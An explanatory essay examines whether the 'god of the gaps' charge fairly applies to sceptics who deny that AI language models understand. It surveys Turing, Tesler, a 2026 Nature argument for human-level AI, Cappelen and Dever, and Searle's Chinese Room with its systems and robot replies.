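# The "God of the Gaps" Objection and Whether AI Systems Understand

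## What the "god of the gaps" charge is and what understanding could mean

A "god of the gaps" argument places God in whatever science has not yet explained. The phrase comes from Christian theology, where believers used it to criticise other believers, but it is now also a common objection to arguments unrelated to religion. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people raise it against sceptics who accept that a new system can translate, pass an exam or write code but deny that it really understands. Those who object think the sceptics use "understanding" as others once used "God", to name whatever machines cannot do or nobody can explain. Whether they are right depends on what exactly they accuse the sceptics of and what the sceptics mean by understanding.

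### The phrase in theology

The evangelist Henry Drummond made an early version of the charge in a series of lectures in 1893. He complained of "reverent minds" who search nature and the books of science for "gaps which they will fill up with God". Drummond accepted evolution as God's way of creating, so his objection was to where his fellow believers looked for God. Ernest Barnes, the Bishop of Birmingham, wrote of a "God of the gaps" in 1933, when he asked whether the beginning of the universe called for a divine push. Counterbalance's *God of the Gaps* credits the phrase to Charles Coulson, an Oxford mathematician and Methodist whose *Science and Christian Belief* appeared in 1955. Barnes used it earlier, but Coulson's book reached a wide public.

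The phrase covers two faults. One is that the gaps shrink as knowledge grows. The German theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer made this point in a letter from a Nazi prison in May 1944, which the website Afterall excerpts as *Dietrich Bonhoeffer on God as a Stop-Gap*. He wrote that if God fills the holes in our knowledge and knowledge keeps growing, then God is "continually in retreat". *In Favor of God-of-the-Gaps Reasoning*, an essay that defends gap arguments, sets out the case against them fairly. People once argued for God from the lack of any other explanation, but science then supplied many of the missing explanations. The gaps became fewer and smaller, so nobody should argue from the ones that are left. This objection rests on science's track record, and it would have little support if the gaps had stayed open for centuries.

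The other fault is an inference from ignorance. Nobody can explain how life began, but this is a fact about the state of biology. It does not favour one cause over another, and would not do so even if the gap never closed. Drummond mocked people who called things divine when they could not explain them, "as if our ignorance of a thing were the stamp of its divinity". He also noticed that once people learn how something came about, they attribute it to nature and suppose that God had no part in it.

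Drummond, Bonhoeffer and Coulson all believed in God and were criticising a way of arguing, not God's existence. Similarly, exposing a bad argument against machine understanding does not show that any machine understands. Bonhoeffer's remedy was to find God "in what we know". A sceptic about AI who took that advice would have to say what understanding is without mentioning what machines happen to be bad at.

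### What a language model is

Most of the current argument concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple arithmetic operations, that engineers train to predict text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that the program first cuts a text into tokens, which are strings of characters that may or may not be words. One common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The program turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, which change each token's numbers based on the text before it. If "baseball" came earlier, the layers remove the animal meaning from the numbers for "bat". The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts billions of parameters so that the network gets better at predicting the next token in huge quantities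 of text from the internet. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, to give answers that human raters prefer and, in many recent systems, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Nobody enters the rules of grammar or a list of facts by hand. The model picks up whatever it has of either in training, which is a large part of why people disagree about what it has.

### Understanding as whatever machines cannot yet do

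L. M. Sacasas, who writes a newsletter on technology and culture, describes a "human of the gaps" model in a passage that Walbert quotes on his blog. In this model, people look for the essence of the human in what no machine can yet do. Sacasas thinks this is as misguided about people as it was about God. An essay from The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical Christian organisation, calls the same habit a "humanity of the gaps". In its examples, people declared that AI would never be creative, translate idiom or win at Go, and AI later painted, translated idiom and won at Go.

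Both writers are worried about human dignity. In *Do Not Resign From Life*, Sacasas observes that aircraft fly faster and farther than the swallow-tailed kite, and that this gives the kite no reason to stop flying. That seems right as a reply to people who base their worth on being unique. But it doesn't address whether machines understand, because someone can believe that human worth has nothing to do with machines and still wonder whether a machine understands a sentence. The *first form* of the charge, that sceptics locate understanding in whatever machines cannot yet do, is about this narrower question.

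An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the post *Don't expect AGI anytime soon*, is a typical case. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do the full range of human mental work.) The post claimed that language models have no model of the world, and offered two sentences as a test: "The dog chased the cat but it got away" and "The dog chased the cat but it tripped and fell". A reader who knows something about chases can tell that "it" is the cat in the first and the dog in the second. The post reported finding no language model that could do so reliably. A commenter then gave each sentence to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, five times, and all ten answers were correct. The commenter said this felt like "a 'god of the gaps' situation", in which an ability stops counting once a model learns it.

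In the rest of the exchange, the author agreed that pointing to failures was not a very strong form of argument, and moved to a different one, about what models can already do. The author also offered another test, which was whether GPT-3 could tell that "the moon is made of green cheese, and cows chew cud" implies that the moon is made of green cheese. GPT-3 kept answering that the moon is not made of cheese. After much coaxing, the commenter got correct answers a little less than half the time, and concluded that GPT-3 probably did not have a decent understanding of propositional logic. So the commenter, who had complained about gaps, also read a failure as a lack of understanding. That was reasonable, because a failure can be good evidence. The first form of the charge is about what sceptics do when the failure goes away.

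Written out in full, it runs like this:

1. Sceptics pointed to a task that machines could not do, and took the failure as a reason to deny that machines understand.
2. Machines later did the task.
3. The sceptics kept the denial, stopped treating the task as a sign of understanding, and pointed to another task that machines still failed.
4. They had no reason for dropping the old task except that a machine had done it.
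5. A denial that people maintain in this way rests on the present limits of machines, and on no account of what understanding is.
6. So the denial, as it stands, gives no good reason to think that machines lack understanding.

Steps 1 to 3 are historical claims that anyone can check, as long as they follow the same sceptics over time. If one critic names translation and another names humour ten years later, neither has changed their standard. The argument depends most on step 4, which is harder to establish because people sometimes learn from a success that the task was easier than it looked, and this is a good reason to drop it. Step 5 raises the question of whether the denial is falsifiable, meaning whether any possible observation would count against it. Further premises are needed to show that machines do understand, or that they will soon do everything on the sceptics' current list.

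### Understanding and the unexplained

The inference from ignorance also has counterparts in AI, and the clearest recent one appeared in *Nature*. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued from the behaviour of language models in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that the answer is yes. Vannacci (2026) replied in *AI and the human mind* that "the known generative mechanism itself" is enough to explain the behaviour, without understanding or intelligence. He wrote that establishing more would require evidence that a system's behaviour "cannot be fully accounted for by its known generative mechanism alone". In an Italian post on the dispute, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, he added that not knowing the details of human thought does not entitle us to claim ignorance about systems we built ourselves.

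The *second form* of the charge is that sceptics of this kind grant understanding only where the mechanism behind a behaviour is unknown. An everyday example of this reasoning is the remark that a chatbot is "just predicting the next word", made as though knowing how the chatbot works settled what it can understand. This repeats the other half of Drummond's point, in which whatever people can explain no longer counts.

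Vannacci relies on a sound principle, that we should not add a further cause to an explanation that already works. But this applies only if understanding would be a further cause, and it might instead be a description of what certain mechanisms do. When physicists explained heat by the motion of molecules, they gave up caloric, a fluid supposed to make things hot, but kept temperature, which turned out to be a feature of that motion. Vannacci treats understanding like caloric. If it is more like temperature, a complete account of a system's mechanism could itself show that the system understands.

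It is also debatable how much of the mechanism anybody knows. Keller and Eisenmann borrow a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who held that a full explanation of an information-processing system has to cover the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical material that carries the procedure out. Engineers know a language model's hardware thoroughly, know the series of matrix multiplications that turns input into output, and chose the training objective themselves. Yet they cannot predict from the objective, the data and the architecture what a model will be able to do, and they find it hard to say what procedure its billions of parameters carry out. They know Vannacci's "known" mechanism roughly as someone knows a program after reading all its machine instructions but understanding the purpose of few of them. This weakens his premise, but a defender of AI who replies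 only that the mechanism is still obscure accepts his rule, and would have to stop crediting the model with understanding once interpretability researchers explained the mechanism.

The same obscurity can also lead people to infer understanding. Suppose a woman shows a chatbot a poem she has written, and the reply picks out a grief that the poem never mentions. She cannot see how predicting words could produce such a reading, and she hears that experts cannot fully explain it either, so she concludes that the system must have understood her. This resembles the argument "nobody knows how life began, so God began it". The *reversed charge* is the complaint that believers infer understanding in AI merely because nobody can explain its behaviour. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* raises a related worry, that readers project understanding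 onto fluent writing and take it for the work of a thoughtful collaborator. Even someone who fully understood the mechanism could make that mistake, because it comes from the fluency of the writing. Not every argument from behaviour relies on a lack of explanation, since a correct reading of a difficult poem is evidence of something in a way that a gap in the theory of neural networks is not.

Vannacci's rule amounts to the claim that if a system demonstrably understands, something in its behaviour must be unexplained. The woman with the poem assumes the converse, that if something in a system's behaviour is unexplained, the system understands. Neither claim follows from the other, so a person could make either mistake alone or reject both claims.

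### Understanding, intelligence and consciousness

Vannacci, like many people, mentions understanding and intelligence together, but they are different. In the debate about human-level AI, intelligence is a general capacity to cope with problems of many kinds, whereas understanding is always of something in particular. A brilliant physicist may not understand any Finnish, and a plumber of average intelligence understands boilers. In their review *Machine understanding*, Chen (not the Chen in *Nature*), Grimm and colleagues (2026) therefore put every such question in the form "Does S understand T?", where S is the system and T is the target. Both have to be specified. S could be language models as a class, one trained model, that model with access to the internet, or the model together with the person prompting it. T could be English syntax, the meanings of words or how objects fall. A positive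 answer for one pair may tell us very little about another.

Whether a system is conscious, meaning whether being that system feels like anything, is another separate question. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness. According to Chen, Grimm and colleagues, earlier writers tended to dismiss the idea, while some recent ones think that consciously imagining things plays an essential part. A person who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth can still gain something from seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. What they gain may be a deeper grade of the same understanding, or a different kind that nothing without experience can have. *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) defends the opposite view, that language models have a genuine semantic intelligence without inner experience, because they are sensitive to the structure of meaning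 and do more than shuffle symbols. Part of its case comes from quantum cognition, which uses the mathematics of quantum theory to model how people think, but one can separate understanding from consciousness without relying on that programme.

### Four ingredients of understanding

Philosophers often start from the idea that to understand something is to see how it fits together, but they disagree about what "seeing" means. Chen, Grimm and colleagues sort the proposals into two core accounts and two further requirements that one can add to either.

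On an *ability-based account*, to understand something is to be able to do certain things with it. The philosopher James Woodward emphasises the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Others extend Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. On their view, a person understands "bottle" if they can use the word properly in different settings, whatever is going on in their head. The account is hard to apply because researchers can't observe abilities directly. They have to infer from a system's answers to a finite set of questions how it would handle others, and models that do very well on a familiar test can do poorly when the questions are changed slightly.

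On a *model-based account*, to understand something is to have the right internal representation or procedure. This fits the common feeling that rote learning isn't understanding, even when it produces the right answers. But the system must also be able to use the representation. If neuroscientists found Newton's law of gravitation encoded in the brain of a student who misapplied it in every exercise, few teachers would say that the student understood it. Researchers also struggle to identify which representations a system has, and often guess from its performance.

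The *causal-history requirement*, which Chen, Grimm and colleagues call etiological, adds that the ability or representation must have come from the right sort of contact with its subject. They imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. The system has never met another patient, Alex B., who is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in the same internal state. Anyone who feels that the system understands Alex but not Alex B. must be relying on history, since its abilities and internal model are the same in both cases. For language models, the dispute is about whether secondhand contact is enough. Some philosophers argue that a model can refer to strawberries because people who had encountered strawberries wrote the text it learned from. Their critics also require either senses and a body or an intention to communicate.

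The *experience requirement* adds that understanding, or at least some understanding, involves conscious experience. A mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter, "You don't know what love is," means that the girl hasn't experienced love, even if she knows the word. Chen, Grimm and colleagues suspect that experience matters mainly as a cause. Perhaps nobody can build an adequate internal model of love without having loved, but then the understanding would consist in the model, and the experience would be how the person acquired it. People also often feel they understand things when they do not, so the experience of seeming to understand is a poor guide to whether they do.

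### Two systems that predict a fall

Chen, Grimm and colleagues test each of these ideas on a pair of imaginary systems. Both take a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP is a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each time with the distance an object was observed to fall. EQUATION calculates the distance from the formula *d* = ½*gt*², where *t* is the time and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION gets some answers wrong because its formula ignores air friction, which affects real measurements.

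Two scientists agree on all of this but disagree about which system has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP, because Dr Benchmark thinks test performance is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode thinks the score is only indirect evidence of understanding, and picks EQUATION because its inner workings capture something about why the numbers come out as they do.

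A model-based account supports Dr Decode. EQUATION contains the relation between time and distance, in which doubling the time quadruples the distance. The table contains that relation at best implicitly, so a reader would have to work it out.

Two people can agree that understanding is an ability and still rank the systems in opposite orders, because they may have different abilities in mind. An ability-based account favours Dr Benchmark on the original test. But suppose the table has entries for whole seconds only, and someone asks about 2.5 seconds. EQUATION returns ½ × 9.8 × 2.5², or about 30.6 metres, and LOOK-UP returns nothing. If the ability that matters is handling new cases, EQUATION understands better despite its lower score.

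Whether either system meets the causal-history requirement depends on facts that the example leaves open. If the entries in LOOK-UP are real measurements, the table is directly tied to particular objects falling through air, and so it might understand those falls, though hardly gravity. We aren't told where EQUATION's formula came from, but the fact that it fits is some evidence that measurements shaped it at some point.

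The experience requirement does not readily settle the question, since presumably neither system feels anything. The closest it comes to an answer is through a comparison with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written instructions. A Chinese speaker presumably experiences the conversation in a way the man does not, and this may be part of why people say that only the speaker understands.

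The two systems also show which sceptics the first form of the charge applies to. Suppose Dr Decode had once predicted that no mere table could score 80% on falling objects. LOOK-UP proves the prediction wrong. Dr Decode can still deny that LOOK-UP understands, because the table does not represent how distance depends on time, and that reason was available before anyone ran the test. Step 4 of the argument fails against such a sceptic, but it succeeds against one who agrees with Dr Benchmark that understanding consists in performance and still dismisses each new good performance. Vannacci's rule does worse on this example, because everybody in the story fully knows EQUATION's one-line mechanism, and Dr Decode cites that mechanism as the reason for crediting EQUATION with the deeper understanding.

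## The case that sceptics change the standard after each success

The complaint is older than language models. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied to an objection to the idea of a thinking machine that he called the argument from various disabilities. Critics who use it accept that machines can do everything mentioned so far, but add that "you will never be able to make one to do X". His examples of X included having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new.

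Turing remarked that people rarely gave reasons for claiming that a machine could never do X. He guessed that they were generalising from the thousands of machines they had seen, all of them ugly and useless for anything outside one narrow purpose. English children similarly decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. On this account, sceptics generalise honestly from feeble machines, and when their forecast proves false, they generalise again from the machines that now exist. Turing also described the second form of the charge, 76 years before Vannacci's letter. He noticed that explaining how a machine could do X makes little impression, because people think the method, being mechanical, must be "really rather base".

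The best-known slogan for the first form comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, but people usually misquote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet. In *CV*, a list of his own adages, Tesler says his actual words, in about 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The misquotation is about which programs people call AI, and a field can rename its solved problems without being unfair to any machine. Tesler's own version is about intelligence itself. He explained the habit by saying that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

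Sceptics' motives are easy to question, though, even without evidence that they changed their standard. In *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), a blogger recalls a friend saying at dinner that the new language models impressed him, and then that they were clearly not intelligent. This reminded the blogger of the old saying that gives the post its title. But nothing in the story shows that the friend had changed his standard for intelligence. He may always have required something that the models lacked.

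The standard now matters commercially too. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reported that an agreement Microsoft and OpenAI updated in October 2025 requires a panel of experts to verify any OpenAI claim to have reached AGI. The panel needs a standard it can state before it looks at the system.

### The argument in *Nature*

The article by Chen and colleagues in *Nature* tries to supply one. Its conclusion is about general intelligence, but it gets there by asking how anybody verifies understanding, so it bears on both. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, quotes several of the main steps, which fit together like this:

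1. Individual humans have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It has no exact threshold, but there are clear cases: a person has it and a pocket calculator does not.
3. When we judge other people, we don't look inside their heads to verify understanding. We infer it from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and the evidence accumulates.
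4. The same kind of evidence should count for machines.
5. Current language models supply that evidence, and more of it than we ask of any one person.
6. So, insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

Johnson, writing for Chen and colleagues' university, explains what they mean by the ability in step 2. It requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within each. It does not require perfection, mastery of every subject or a brain-like design. The evidence in step 5 comes in three tiers. At the lowest, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make. In February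 2026 Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the expert tier.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the facts better than its rivals do, as when a doctor infers measles from a certain rash. The main rival here is that a model is a "stochastic parrot", which recombines patterns from its training text without understanding them and must therefore fail on truly new problems. To its credit, this hypothesis makes a prediction. But when models solve problems that look new, its defenders can always reply that the problems weren't new enough. According to Chen and colleagues, hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" express "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". This criticism is fair against anyone who keeps the hypothesis and only postpones the predicted failure. No result could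 contradict the claim that models will fail on problems that are new enough, unless the speaker says beforehand what counts as new enough.

The article treats several other objections as demands for things intelligence doesn't need. Models don't act unprompted, but neither does the Oracle of Delphi in the article's example, which gives accurate answers only when asked. Models need far more text than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took one. Models invent facts, but people also have false memories and assert them confidently. Models have no bodies, but we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio.

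These comparisons show that we can imagine intelligence without any one of the missing features, but it is harder to say whether something could lack all of them and still be intelligent. The reply about bodies also has a problem, which Daniel Story pointed out in the discussion under the Daily Nous post. The article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then calls it an anthropocentric bias to ask for human tasks that involve movement. "Almost all" allows some exceptions, but it would be inconsistent for believers to drop a task because machines can't do it while objecting when sceptics drop tasks that machines have done.

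Chen and colleagues also reply to an objection that bears directly on understanding, which is that language models have no world model, meaning no representation of the surroundings their words describe. They answer that a system has a world model if it can predict how things would turn out under other conditions. This is an ability-based account, whereas the critics usually have in mind a model-based account, which concerns something inside the system. On the critics' account, good predictions are evidence for a world model, but someone still has to rule out other explanations for them.

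### From a good answer to a mind

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that philosophers should start from what anyone can observe, not from a definition. On their view, if you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that it's Paris. They then argue that some mental states imply others. Whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows things also believes them. Answering is an action, actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. Their argument leaves out consciousness.

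Those who make this case say that good answers are strong evidence of understanding, not that understanding consists in giving them. If we find a man standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. In the same way, they argue, a philosopher who imagines a machine that answers well without understanding has shown only that the evidence could mislead us.

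Turing's X appears in the book as the "Game of Lacks". The sceptic says that ChatGPT lacks a body, a concept of truth or the capacity for pleasure, and so cannot understand, believe or want anything. Cappelen and Dever reply in each case either that the missing thing isn't necessary or that ChatGPT has it in an unfamiliar form. Sometimes they use the sceptic's own premise to argue that ChatGPT has the supposedly missing thing. Suppose detectives have a signed confession from Smith, and someone objects that the murderer must have owned a gun and Smith probably didn't. The detectives should conclude that Smith owned a gun. Likewise, if answering questions requires understanding, and ChatGPT plainly answers questions, then ChatGPT understands.

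This argument works only if the observation is as reliable as a confession. A sceptic will say that we observe ChatGPT producing text that serves as an answer, and that the dispute is about whether it understood the question. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without them. They would put the success rate at well over 99%, since hardly anyone attributes beliefs to a refrigerator. Even ELIZA, an early chatbot that used simple rules to produce canned replies, fooled people only briefly, if at all.

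They raise the best objection to this themselves in a footnote, which is that we may be good at detecting people, and detect minds only because people have them. They answer that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. But our record of detecting minds comes from a world in which almost nothing without a mind could hold a conversation. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, compares the situation to shopping for fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if you know that many people have been working hard to make things that look like apples. Since developers train language models to continue human writing, a quick look at the writing is weaker evidence of a mind than it used to be. People can still test a model further by asking it harder questions, much as a shopper can bite the apple.

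### Understanding "in any falsifiable sense"

In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, Agüera y Arcas (2022) questioned LaMDA, a chatbot built by Google, where he was a vice president. He told it that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", and asked what broke. LaMDA said the bottle. When he said he had dropped a violin on the bowling ball, it said the violin. He noted that no web page had described these events, so LaMDA was not repeating an answer it had found. From examples like this he argued that statistics "do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". He thought no observation could count against a philosopher's claim that LaMDA was only manipulating symbols. He wrote that until somebody can tell real understanding from fake, we should "probably just retire the idea of 'fake understanding.'"

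Agüera y Arcas's own example suggests a way to tell real understanding from fake. The word "broke" appears near bottles and violins far more often than near bowling balls, so a program that tracked only which words appear together would get both answers right. If the bottle were steel and the bowling ball thin glass, the program would still pick the bottle as the thing that broke, while anyone who understood the situation would pick the ball. "Fake understanding" therefore has at least one falsifiable sense. This helps Agüera y Arcas more than it hurts him, because passing such tests disproves the suspicion that a model relies only on word associations, and anyone who still calls its understanding fake has to say what else they mean.

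Robert Wright makes a similar demand in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*. He says sceptics may raise the standard if they name what else understanding requires. But those who say that computers can't understand because they aren't conscious have, he argues, made their argument "impervious to counterargument", since we can't know whether computers have experiences. Wright's version of the charge is stronger than a ban on changing standards, because it allows people to learn from a machine's success that a test was too easy.

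### What the denial leads people to expect

In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) argues that the word "understand" matters because most people who say that AI can't really think infer a lot from that. They conclude that it won't discover anything new, or that it can't plan and so isn't especially dangerous. Above all, they expect it to do badly whenever it has to reason through an unfamiliar case. Masley does not claim that AI is conscious. He points out that nobody objects to saying that a forklift "lifts" things, although lifting was once something only living creatures did. In his view, using or avoiding a human word for a machine is a mistake when it misleads people about what the machine can do.

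This gives the dispute practical consequences, but it does not alone show that the denial is false. "AI doesn't understand" leads to a prediction only with the further assumption that things without understanding will fail at certain tasks. A sceptic who rejects that assumption can agree with Masley about everything AI will do. But the denial then gives no basis for predictions, so this sceptic can't use it as a reason to think AI will stall. Masley's rule applies to believers as well. A lawyer who says that a model understands contracts will expect it to handle a reworded clause, and her description is misleading if the model can't.

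### Memorisation, shallow cues and understanding

To be the best explanation of what models do, understanding has to explain it better than two alternatives. A model might have memorised its answers, or it might rely on shallow cues, which are features of a question that usually go with the right answer but have nothing to do with why it is right. A horse called Clever Hans seemed to answer arithmetic questions by stamping his hoof, but he was responding to small changes in his trainer's posture.

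Predicting the next word is a task, and a system might do it by memory, by cues or by working out what the text is about. "It's just predicting the next word" is therefore not a further rival explanation of the system's success. Cappelen and Dever call this kind of dismissal the "Just an X" fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it doesn't follow that it is *just* that and has no value. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, likewise say that such dismissals need further justification.

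Memorisation and understanding predict different results, but only on some questions. Suppose a system that has memorised its answers and a system that understands would each get a famous exam question right 95% of the time. A right answer is then no evidence for either explanation. Now suppose the memoriser would get a new question, written after training ended, right 10% of the time, and the system that understands would get it right 90% of the time. A right answer multiplies the odds in favour of understanding by nine, and two independent right answers multiply them by 81. These figures are invented, but they show why a perfect score on old exams can be weaker evidence than a few right answers to new questions.

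Simple storage of whole answers is easy to rule out. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, strings of twenty words. Even if just one in 10²⁰ made sense as a question, a lookup table would need 10⁴⁰ entries. Maudlin accepts that a table covering every conversation would be larger than the visible universe, but he thinks its size is irrelevant because the mere idea of such a table shows that intelligence can't consist in behaviour. He is right that intelligence can't be defined as behaviour, but size still matters when we draw inferences about systems that people have actually built.

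It is harder to rule out that a system has memorised patterns of problem and solution. Cappelen and Dever discuss the old puzzle of a farmer who must ferry a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river in a small boat. When someone gave ChatGPT a version in which the boat was large enough for everything, it produced a complicated series of crossings. When the user told it to read carefully and not assume this was a familiar puzzle, it put everything in the boat. Cappelen and Dever compare it to a student who reads too quickly. That may be right, but the warning also hinted that the familiar answer was wrong. One could test this by giving the same warning with the original puzzle and seeing whether the system keeps the correct solution or follows the hint and abandons it.

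The pattern of errors can also help show whether a system understands. A system that relies on memory should get worse as questions become less familiar, even when they are easy, and one that relies on a cue should fail wherever the cue suggests the wrong answer. A system that understands should mostly fail on hard questions. It should also cope with follow-up questions, which Turing thought examiners use to tell whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the writer answers that it wouldn't scan.

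A model may understand some things and only appear to understand others. Cappelen and Dever imagine a safecracker who fails on his first job. If he can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones, his employers should credit him with that narrower skill and choose jobs that suit it. If nobody can find a pattern in his failures, saying that he can only "go through safecracking motions" doesn't help them predict which locks he can open. Sceptics can likewise lower their estimate of a model without retreating in the way that Chen and colleagues complain about, by describing a narrower ability and saying in advance where it will fail.

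Cappelen and Dever also argue that a method based on cues can become so good that it is no longer an alternative to understanding. Their Clever Mathematician proves theorems by watching the faces of his audience, much as Clever Hans watched his trainer. He reads them so well that he can prove one result and use it to prove another. At some point, they say, he is simply a mathematician. Yet he would prove nothing in an empty room, which suggests that the mathematical understanding belongs to him and his audience together. A language model can be tested in the same way, by seeing how well it does when the person asking gives no hints.

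A model that passed all these tests would have what *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks. The paper already grants that language models can abstract and apply what they learn in one domain to another. It denies that they have human-like understanding, which it takes to involve a body and experience. Further successes at answering questions would not count against this denial, and a sceptic who held it from the beginning has not changed the standard.

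## The case that no performance can establish understanding

Some sceptics hold that a computer could answer every question as well as a person does and still understand nothing, because running a program is the wrong sort of process to produce understanding. The first form of the charge does not apply to them, since they never predicted that machines would fail and so have no failed forecast to explain away. They do need to show that a system can give good answers without understanding, and to give a reason to think that this is true of computers.

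### Searle's Chinese Room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle 1980), the best-known argument of this kind, began as a criticism of one program. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written software that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. The story never says whether he ate it. Readers infer that he didn't, and Schank's program could give the same answer because it held general information about restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story. Searle's paper argues that neither this program nor any better one could understand anything just by being a program.

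Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself alone in a locked room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing other symbols back. He doesn't know that the first batch contains general information about restaurants, the second a story, and the third questions about the story, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. With practice and good enough rules, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. The same people also pass him stories in English, and he answers questions about those in the ordinary way. From the answers alone, nobody outside could tell that he understands English but not Chinese.

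The argument he draws from this has six steps:

1. According to the view Searle calls strong AI, anything that runs the right program understands Chinese for that reason.
2. In the room, Searle runs the program. He does what a computer does, which is to identify symbols by shape and follow rules about them.
3. Searle doesn't understand any Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.
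5. A computer that runs the program has nothing relevant that Searle lacks.
6. So the computer doesn't understand Chinese either.

If steps 1 to 4 work, they refute strong AI, but they leave open the possibility that some computers understand for a reason other than their program. Searle accepts that something can run a program and understand for another reason, because he thinks human brains do so, under some description. His verdict on computers therefore depends on step 5. He supports it by noting that the same program could run on water pipes, or on small stones and a roll of toilet paper, and he thinks it absurd to credit these with knowing Chinese. These examples give good reason to doubt that the program produces understanding, but less reason to doubt that silicon chips could. Searle himself thinks experiments would have to settle which materials could do what brains do.

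The story illustrates a more general argument. A program handles symbols only by their form, whereas a belief has content. The belief that it is raining is about rain, and is true only if it is raining. Philosophers call this aboutness *intentionality*. If you type "2 plus 2 equals?" and the computer prints "4", Searle says, nothing in the computer connects that mark with the number four. The computer has syntax (rules for arranging symbols) but no semantics (what the symbols stand for). The room is supposed to make it obvious that no amount of syntax is enough for semantics.

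If Searle is right, his argument applies to more than computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that he also wanted to refute functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of its causal role, whatever it is made of.

### The systems and robot replies

The man in the room is only one part of what produces the answers, along with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. According to the *systems reply*, the whole system understands Chinese although the man doesn't. Step 4 therefore doesn't follow from step 3, because the man doesn't run the program alone. He is more like the processor inside a computer, and nobody claimed that the processor understands Chinese.

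Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The system would then have no parts outside him. If he doesn't understand Chinese, Searle says, the system can't either, because it is "just a part of him". But a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A cell in a man's skin can divide in two without the man doing so. Searle therefore needs a further argument to show that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing in him does.

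Searle considers the possibility that one head holds two systems, one for English and one for Chinese. He objects that the English system knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese system knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". That fairly describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols, but the systems reply is about the system, not the man. Searle also says that the reply assumes what it ought to prove, since the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it produces the right answers. This objection works against anyone who offers the reply as proof that the room understands Chinese, but someone who only wants to show that the man's ignorance doesn't settle the matter can accept it.

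His other objection is that the reply would credit far too many things with minds. A stomach takes something in, processes it and puts something out, and under some description it too runs a program. The natural response is that stomachs don't answer questions about hamburgers. Searle replies that the Chinese symbols carry information only for the people outside the room, who could treat digestion as information too. His answer depends on the claim that the symbols in a computer have meaning only for its programmers and users, which the thought experiment did not establish.

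According to the *robot reply*, a computer's symbols would refer to things if the computer were put in a robot with a camera and limbs, and its program controlled how the robot walked and hammered nails. Searle first points out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and follows the same kind of rules as before. He still understands nothing, so he concludes that the robot doesn't either. Anyone unpersuaded by his answer to the systems reply will be unpersuaded by this one, because the robot is not the man inside it and might understand even if he doesn't.

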